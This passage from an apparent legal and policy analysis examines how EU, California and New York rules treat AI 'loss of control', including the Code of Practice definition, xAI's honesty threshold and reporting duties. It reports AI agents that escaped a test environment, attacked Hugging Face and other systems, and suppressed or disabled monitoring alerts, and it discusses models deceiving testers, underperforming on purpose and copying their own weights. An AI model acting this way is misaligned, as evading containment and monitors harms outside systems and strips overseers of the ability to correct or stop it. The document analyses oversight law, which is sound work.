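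The new dates also affect which systems the rules cover. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore buy CV-sorting software in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the provider makes only minor updates.

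### No cases yet

The duties don't apply yet, so no authority has fined anyone under Article 14 and no court has interpreted it, and any account of what "effectively" or "properly" requires is a prediction. Even before the postponement, McCormack and colleagues expected useful enforcement experience and case law to take several years. The first decisions on human oversight will now probably come in 2028 or later, about nine years after the expert group published its guidelines.

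The closest existing cases come from data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can try to avoid the restriction by adding a person at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides.

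That same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The judges were not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the employees were qualified to do or how they had influenced the outcome. An authority checking the same things at the exam board would need its logs, its staffing figures and an hour-long interview with one of the examiners.

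## Loss of control in the EU rules for general-purpose models

Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on what a system is used for. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind most chatbots and agents, applies regardless of use. Its duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The chapter brought terms such as "alignment", "deception" and "loss of control" from safety research into EU law and the documents that implement it.

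### From voluntary declarations to recital 110

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The legislators added them later and explained their worries in recital 110. They wrote that "international approaches" had identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and to models that copy themselves or train other models.

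Both ideas came from voluntary documents. The first is in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a British summit in November 2023. The second is in a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. About five weeks after the summit, EU negotiators agreed on a law that borrowed from both.

The recital doesn't specify whose intent a model should follow, but it has an advantage over "human-centric", because it helps to explain a term that an operative provision uses. Article 55 requires the providers of the most capable models to:

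- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate "systemic risks", including those that stem from the model's development
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't mention control, so a provider could argue that a model resisting shutdown is a technical fault and not a systemic risk, but a judge who looked at recital 110 would probably disagree.

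A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who drafted the detailed rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

### "Loss of control" in the drafts

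Article 56 leaves the details to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps to draw up. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, is a computer scientist well known for warning about loss of control. Drafts of the code came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

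In the first draft, loss of control meant being unable to control powerful autonomous models, and the use of AI to automate AI research was a separate risk. By the third draft, the experts had merged the two risks, and they then rewrote the definition for the final text.

| Element | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning | Inability to oversee and control autonomous models | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
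| Scale of harm | May result in large-scale threats to safety or security | Not part of the definition |
| Evading human oversight | Part of the definition | Moved to a list of capabilities that can cause systemic risks |
| Power-seeking | Not part of the definition | Named as a possible cause |
| Deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals | Part of the definition | Named as possible causes |

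The final definition is more precise than "inability to oversee and control", which could describe almost any large software project. A tester can give a model new instructions, retrain it or shut it down, and record how often each attempt works. The definition's three actions, directing, modifying and shutting down, are also close to what Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tolerate. The definition is better than anything in Article 14 or the Chinese review measures, because neither covers a system's resistance to being modified.

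The appendices to the final text also distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its "propensities" (what it tends to do). The listed propensities include misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes to its goals, and collusion with other AI models. The distinction is useful because a model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so.

The experts gave up some precision elsewhere. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for the most capable models, which the final text reduced to ten. The draft also dropped key performance indicators, which could have set numbers that every company had to meet, in favour of more detailed reporting.

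It is not clear who asked for the changes to "loss of control". The experts credited feedback from providers, civil society and independent specialists without saying who had proposed what. The loudest public dispute was about another risk, large-scale discrimination, which the third draft had moved to a list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the experts were narrowing the law. Under the final text, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights but may conclude that none of them is systemic. They don't have that choice with four other risks, which CSET notes they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

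### Who signed

The Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive evidence. A company that doesn't sign has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

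So the chapter with the most unusual vocabulary was not the main obstacle, at least for xAI. Companies had already written about loss of control in their own safety policies, and the Code leaves them much freedom in how they handle it.

### What a signatory has to do

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, the signatory works out scenarios in which people might lose control of the model. It then evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

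The company needs "systemic risk tiers" for that decision. These must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, though the company may add propensities or other metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, a company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for loss of control. It must also leave a safety margin, partly because the model's safeguards may fail or the model may be more capable than it appeared in tests.

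Under the Code, a company's tiers must cover a model's capabilities, but covering its propensities is optional. This fits loss of control awkwardly, because that risk depends on both. A company could define a tier as "able to copy itself to an outside server" and test for it reliably, but it would still need other evidence to know whether the model would do so without being asked.

The evaluation rules provide some of that evidence. Companies must use methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. Unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model, to its written reasoning where available, and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

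If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It can withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, monitoring outputs and defending against a model's attempts to subvert other safeguards. None of the examples is a tested way of shutting the model down, even though losing the ability to do so is part of the definition of loss of control. The section on security treats a model that steals its own parameters as an insider threat, along with disloyal employees, and recommends isolated environments to contain it.

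Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. With some exceptions, it updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months. The report should cover changes that affect safeguards, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

Another commitment requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company. They are presumed to have done so properly if, among other things, a board committee oversees the process and a risk officer who doesn't also run product development monitors it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist. Lauren Edelman's theory would predict that people come to equate such structures with safety. But the presumption covers only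 the assignment of responsibilities, so a company that meets these conditions still has to justify its decision to release the model.

### One company's threshold

In August 2025, the month it signed the safety chapter, xAI published a *Risk Management Framework* that set a numerical limit for loss of control. The company would deploy a model only if its "dishonesty rate" was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether language models lie under pressure.

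MASK first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it represents as true. It then gives the model a reason to state something else, for example by making it the spokesperson for a company with something to hide, and checks whether the answer contradicts the earlier ones. The test therefore measures honesty much as Evans and colleagues defined it, and anyone can repeat it.

xAI kept "loss of control" as a heading, but the measurable threshold it set is for honesty under pressure. A model that always told the truth could still keep working after someone tried to shut it down, and one that often lied when playing a spokesperson could stop immediately when told to. Dishonesty is relevant because a model that deceives people is harder to correct, but it is only one possible cause of losing control.

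The limit was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass. A dishonesty rate measures a propensity, so it is hard to see how it could meet the Code's requirement for tiers based on capabilities. xAI said it planned to add thresholds from other tests, and its framework was an early one, so the AI Office may have asked for more since.

A threshold closer to the Code's definition would measure whether the model stops when ordered to. Testers could give an agent 1,000 long programming tasks, order it to stop partway through each one, and count the runs in which it or anything it had started carried on. The company would have to commit in advance to a maximum, say one run in 1,000, and to withholding the model if the model exceeded it. The Code allows a company to add such a test to its capability tiers but does not require this particular test.

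### The first requests for information

For the first year, the AI Office could only encourage providers to comply. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability.

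The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the providers of the most capable models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that earlier supervision had been very cooperative. The AI Office also opened three channels for outsiders: a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

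Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it doesn't answer that.

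These questions are sensible, and a few years ago it would have been surprising for a regulator's letter to ask about an AI stealing itself. But they mostly concern safeguards around the model, and none of those Virkkunen described covers how often the model obeys an order to stop.

### Which incidents companies must report

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

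Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) both confirm that OpenAI did notify the AI Office. The complaint could still be fair if the notice came after the blog post. But what happened next gives more support to Benifei's broader concern that regulators depend on companies to tell them.

In September, independent researchers alleged that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv inferred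 that the company might be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

The Act allows a narrow reading because it defines a serious incident by the resulting harm: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent escapes human direction for a week but damages nothing, the escape may not qualify. Safety researchers would most want to know about such a case, because the developer could still learn from the failure before it caused harm.

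The Code is somewhat broader. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights to the outside, within five days of learning that their model was involved. After a near miss, a company may have to update its report on the model but doesn't have to file a separate incident report. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

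### Models that escape during testing

A more basic objection is that the Act may not cover such incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

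Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubted that the AI Office had the authority. Under Article 2, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The escapes happened during testing, so on this reading the companies had no obligations to the AI Office until release.

There are good arguments that the exemption does not cover all development. Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. The Code's signatories also recognised that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. And the exemption was presumably meant for experiments that stay in the laboratory, though its wording excludes only testing in real-world conditions.

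One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read the duty as starting when a company releases the model and then also covering the model's earlier development. This would let the AI Office ask how OpenAI had contained a model it later sold. It would not help much with models that are never sold, and the leading developers keep some of their strongest models in-house. So the EU's best definition of loss of control might not bind a company during the period when control is least certain.

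Virkkunen took the broader view in a speech in Dublin, saying that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Article 55 doesn't use the words "direction", "oversight" or "control", so a court would have to base a duty of human control on the term "systemic risk".

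In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December, it had announced no fine and had not ordered any company to withdraw a model.

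Some critics think this is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, who drafted the opinion that proposed Article 4a, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, three organisations joined by members of Parliament and researchers urged the EU to be ready to evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those declarations.

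*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. By the autumn, the AI safety unit had about 40. The experts who wrote the Code had recommended 100, with much higher pay and a team of recruiters to compete for specialists with the companies to be inspected.

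## Loss of control in California and New York law

The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't expressly require a developer to be able to switch its model off. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed this requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. Loss of control is one of those incidents, but only if it kills or injures someone. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold.

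### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the earlier one as it stood that June. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before training such a model, a developer had to "implement the capability to enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model itself, and any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down when it would use this power. Companies that rent out large computing clusters needed a similar power over their customers' training runs.

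An inspector could have checked compliance with this duty by running a trial shutdown, so the bill was more precise about control than most of the ethics documents. However, it dealt with the developer's equipment and did not address whether a model would resist being shut down.

The duty also might not have covered a copy that a model made of itself on a stranger's server, because the developer would arguably no longer control that copy. The committee reassured programmers who share models openly that the duty covered only "rogue models they themselves control", so the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

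SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if nobody was hurt. Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, the escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a critical failure of the controls on it.

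Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to rules not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then appointed a working group, which reported in June 2025.

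Ziosi (2026) explains the resulting approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. The state gathers evidence first, because rules made too early may be useless and waiting too long may leave society exposed. It trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and gives public bodies some power to check. Incident reports are central to this plan because events that nobody has to report add nothing to the evidence.

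### From shutdown to disclosure

SB 53 did not bring back the shutdown duty. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed instead that developers be required to disclose whether they retained the ability to shut down a model under their control in a critical incident (*SB 53*, 2025). The committee called this "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have complied by disclosing that it had not retained that ability.

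That would still have been useful because customers, insurers and journalists would have had an answer on record. A false answer could also have breached the bill's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

By September the bill no longer included even the shutdown question. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer must cover in its published safety framework, and the ability to shut a model down is not among them. The closest is how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The committee writes that lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but does not say who objected to the shutdown question. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry was divided, with Anthropic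 supporting the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposing it.

| Subject | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry one out | Developer must disclose whether it can | No provision |
| Model acting outside human control | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
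| Theft or escape of weights | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Model deceiving its developer | No separate category | Reportable outside tests designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |

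Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that this limit applies to each violation.

### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
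- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

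California's law does not define "loss of control", whereas the EU's Code of Practice at least lists directing, modifying and shutting down a model as forms of control. California kept the researchers' term but made the duty to report depend mainly on a different property, whether someone is injured. An escape that harms nobody may go unreported, as with serious incidents under the EU AI Act. But if a warehouse robot running on a frontier model ignores one order to stop and breaks a worker's wrist, that is a reportable loss of control.

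The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, and it comes closest to the researchers' concerns. One of Soares and colleagues' four conditions for a corrigible agent was that it should not deceive its programmers. But the Californian category has several conditions of its own. An agent may not meet them if it disables a monitor openly, or if its deception succeeds but doesn't clearly make a catastrophe more likely.

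Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, though the Office doesn't have to review them. All reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office will produce an annual summary without names.

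### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Like SB 1047, the Act's original text made an incident reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model acting autonomously without a user's request could qualify. The text also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not include SB 1047's shutdown duty.

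Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments in early 2026. The amended law drops the ban on deployment and largely adopts California's terms, including "critical safety incident". New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

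The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both laws with a newer Illinois law because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's duties start on 1 January 2027, too late to require a report about the attack on Hugging Face. Even after that date, a faster reporting deadline will help little with escapes that nobody has to report.

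In February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). President Trump had already issued an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI.

### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 also addresses loss of control through its rules on models that developers use internally. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer handles catastrophic risk from these models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, according to Cal OES's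 *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking a promise to keep its models under control, though it doesn't require that control itself. How much this achieves depends on how specific the promise is. A commitment to halt any agent within one minute could be tested by timing the shutdown, but a commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is so vague that a company could hardly break it.

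The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from OpenAI. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said the model had reached the "high" threshold but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without these safeguards.

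OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's safety report, which stated that the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

A court might accept that explanation. But OpenAI clarified the wording in the report released with the model, which is late for anyone trying to hold the company to the framework. Other developers could reasonably conclude that ambiguous wording is safer than precise wording. SB 53 also exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest misjudgement about autonomy would probably not count as a misleading claim. No public enforcement action seems to have followed the complaint.

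### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. Hundreds of agents running on these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General later filed against OpenAI. KQED reported that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

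No court has applied SB 53's definition to these facts, but a plain reading rules out most of it.

The agents were acting outside human direction, and OpenAI could not readily stop them because it had not noticed what they were doing. But no deaths or injuries have been reported, so the loss-of-control category doesn't apply. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered financial and property damage. Hugging Face presumably had to spend money investigating and repairing the breach, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under that version.

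**Access to weights.** This category has the same condition about injury. The agents would also have had to access the weights of a frontier model, and most of the models people share on Hugging Face are far too small to count as frontier models.

The agents' conduct closely fits the description of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the known damage is far below $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk "materialises" as soon as a model does one of the listed things and causes some harm. A judge would be unlikely to adopt that reading, because it would make the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion almost pointless.

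The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents **deceived** OpenAI. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. An autonomous attack on an outside company is also reasonable evidence of increased catastrophic risk, though OpenAI could reply that this attack came nowhere near a catastrophe. But deception is hard to show here. Breaking out of a closed environment doesn't require deceiving anyone, and the agents had little need to deceive OpenAI if, as the attorney general alleges, it "ignored or missed" signs of the escape for weeks.

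The category will be harder to apply as developers hand monitoring over to AI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. An agent that fools such a monitor has subverted the developer's monitoring, but whether it has used deception "against the frontier developer" is debatable.

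At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services took the narrow view and said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho's article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 did not cover later disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's models either, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. But LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the hack triggered a duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

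OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, since nothing prevents a developer from doing so. Neither the company nor the state appears to have said that it did, and journalists cannot use the public records law to obtain a report because these reports are exempt. Even the annual summary may not show whether OpenAI filed one, because the Office has to remove names from it.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

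In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major developer to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

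Parts of SB 53 already apply before release. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, and the report form covers internal use. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a company could argue that a partly trained model isn't one yet. OpenAI's amendment would settle this.

Its definition of a serious incident would change more. It covers "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", a near miss would count, and the attack on Hugging Face would easily qualify. But the definition covers only risks to third parties. The attorney general alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. OpenAI would still not have to report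 this if no outsider's data was at risk, even though agents that control a developer's own computers may be able to disable the means of stopping them.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI had assured people that it tested models under strict control. According to the complaint, it deliberately left out or removed the protections its public models have and failed to follow its internal policies. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, blaming OpenAI's decisions rather than the agents.

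The complaint's title page cites two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's nuisance law lets public officials act against conditions that harm the public. SB 53 does not appear on the title page or in the introduction. It could still apply, because a business practice that breaches another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation about internal policies could support such a claim if OpenAI's published framework contained the same commitments.

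Public nuisance is a bold theory for this case, but California courts have accepted it for dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew. He must also show harm to the public, not only to Hugging Face, and he argues in the complaint that the tests threaten any computer connected to the internet. The complaint lists other alleged targets, including databases of widely used code and foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

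Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". He also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

"Loss of control" has a broader meaning in the complaint than in SB 53. If none of the 80 or more cases injured anyone, none was a reportable loss of control under the statute. Some might still be reportable as deception. In early October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state would depend on how the agents did it.

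Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

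Other states have also turned to general laws. In August a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who speak up, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that this testing was safe.

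### Whether the narrow definition mattered

California was able to sue despite the definition, and a suit under SB 53 alone might have achieved less. The penalty for a late report is at most $1 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, whereas a nuisance claim can lead to a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI could argue from the definition that lawmakers considered loss of control and chose to regulate only the kind that causes injury. California's Supreme Court limited this type of defence in *Cel-Tech* (1999), a case about mobile phone sales. It held that another law blocks an unfair competition claim only if that law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 doesn't require a report about an escape that hurts nobody, but the lack of a reporting requirement doesn't clearly permit the escape.

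The definition did more harm by limiting what the state learned. SB 53 was meant to gather evidence, but the most informative incidents of its first year fell outside its main reporting categories. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the July attack public themselves, and the state then issued subpoenas for information about other incidents. Ziosi therefore says California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents is reported.

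There are good arguments for a narrow definition. If one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a duty to report every case could overwhelm a small office with minor events, and companies might start using a narrower definition in their own records. Ziosi treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices facing California. A risk-based test like SB 1047's would be a reasonable compromise, because it covers a serious near miss but not an agent that opens the wrong file. Companies would still argue about which incidents "demonstrably" increase a risk.

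Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack within 72 hours, since the failure of the test environment was a critical failure of technical controls and arguably increased the risk of a much worse attack. But the bill may not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could presumably have switched off its own machines, but by its own account it didn't know there was a reason to. A duty to report has the same weakness, because the deadline starts only when the developer finds out. Independent audits were more likely to expose poor monitoring in advance. Lawmakers moved the audits up to 2026 in the version Newsom vetoed, then dropped them from SB 53.

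Newsom's spokesperson answered Wiener's criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had rejected, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, two days after Bonta's suit, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

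The updating procedure in SB 53 is narrower than the spokesperson suggested. By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department does not have to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident, and only the legislature can remove the condition that someone has to be hurt.

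## Transparent: explanations and documents about a system

SB 53 relies on documents that companies publish about themselves. Other transparency laws similarly require companies to describe a system's data, design or performance. Fewer laws let a person ask why a system decided against them. The EU has both kinds of duty, which have roots in the 2019 ethics guidelines.

### Three parts of a principle

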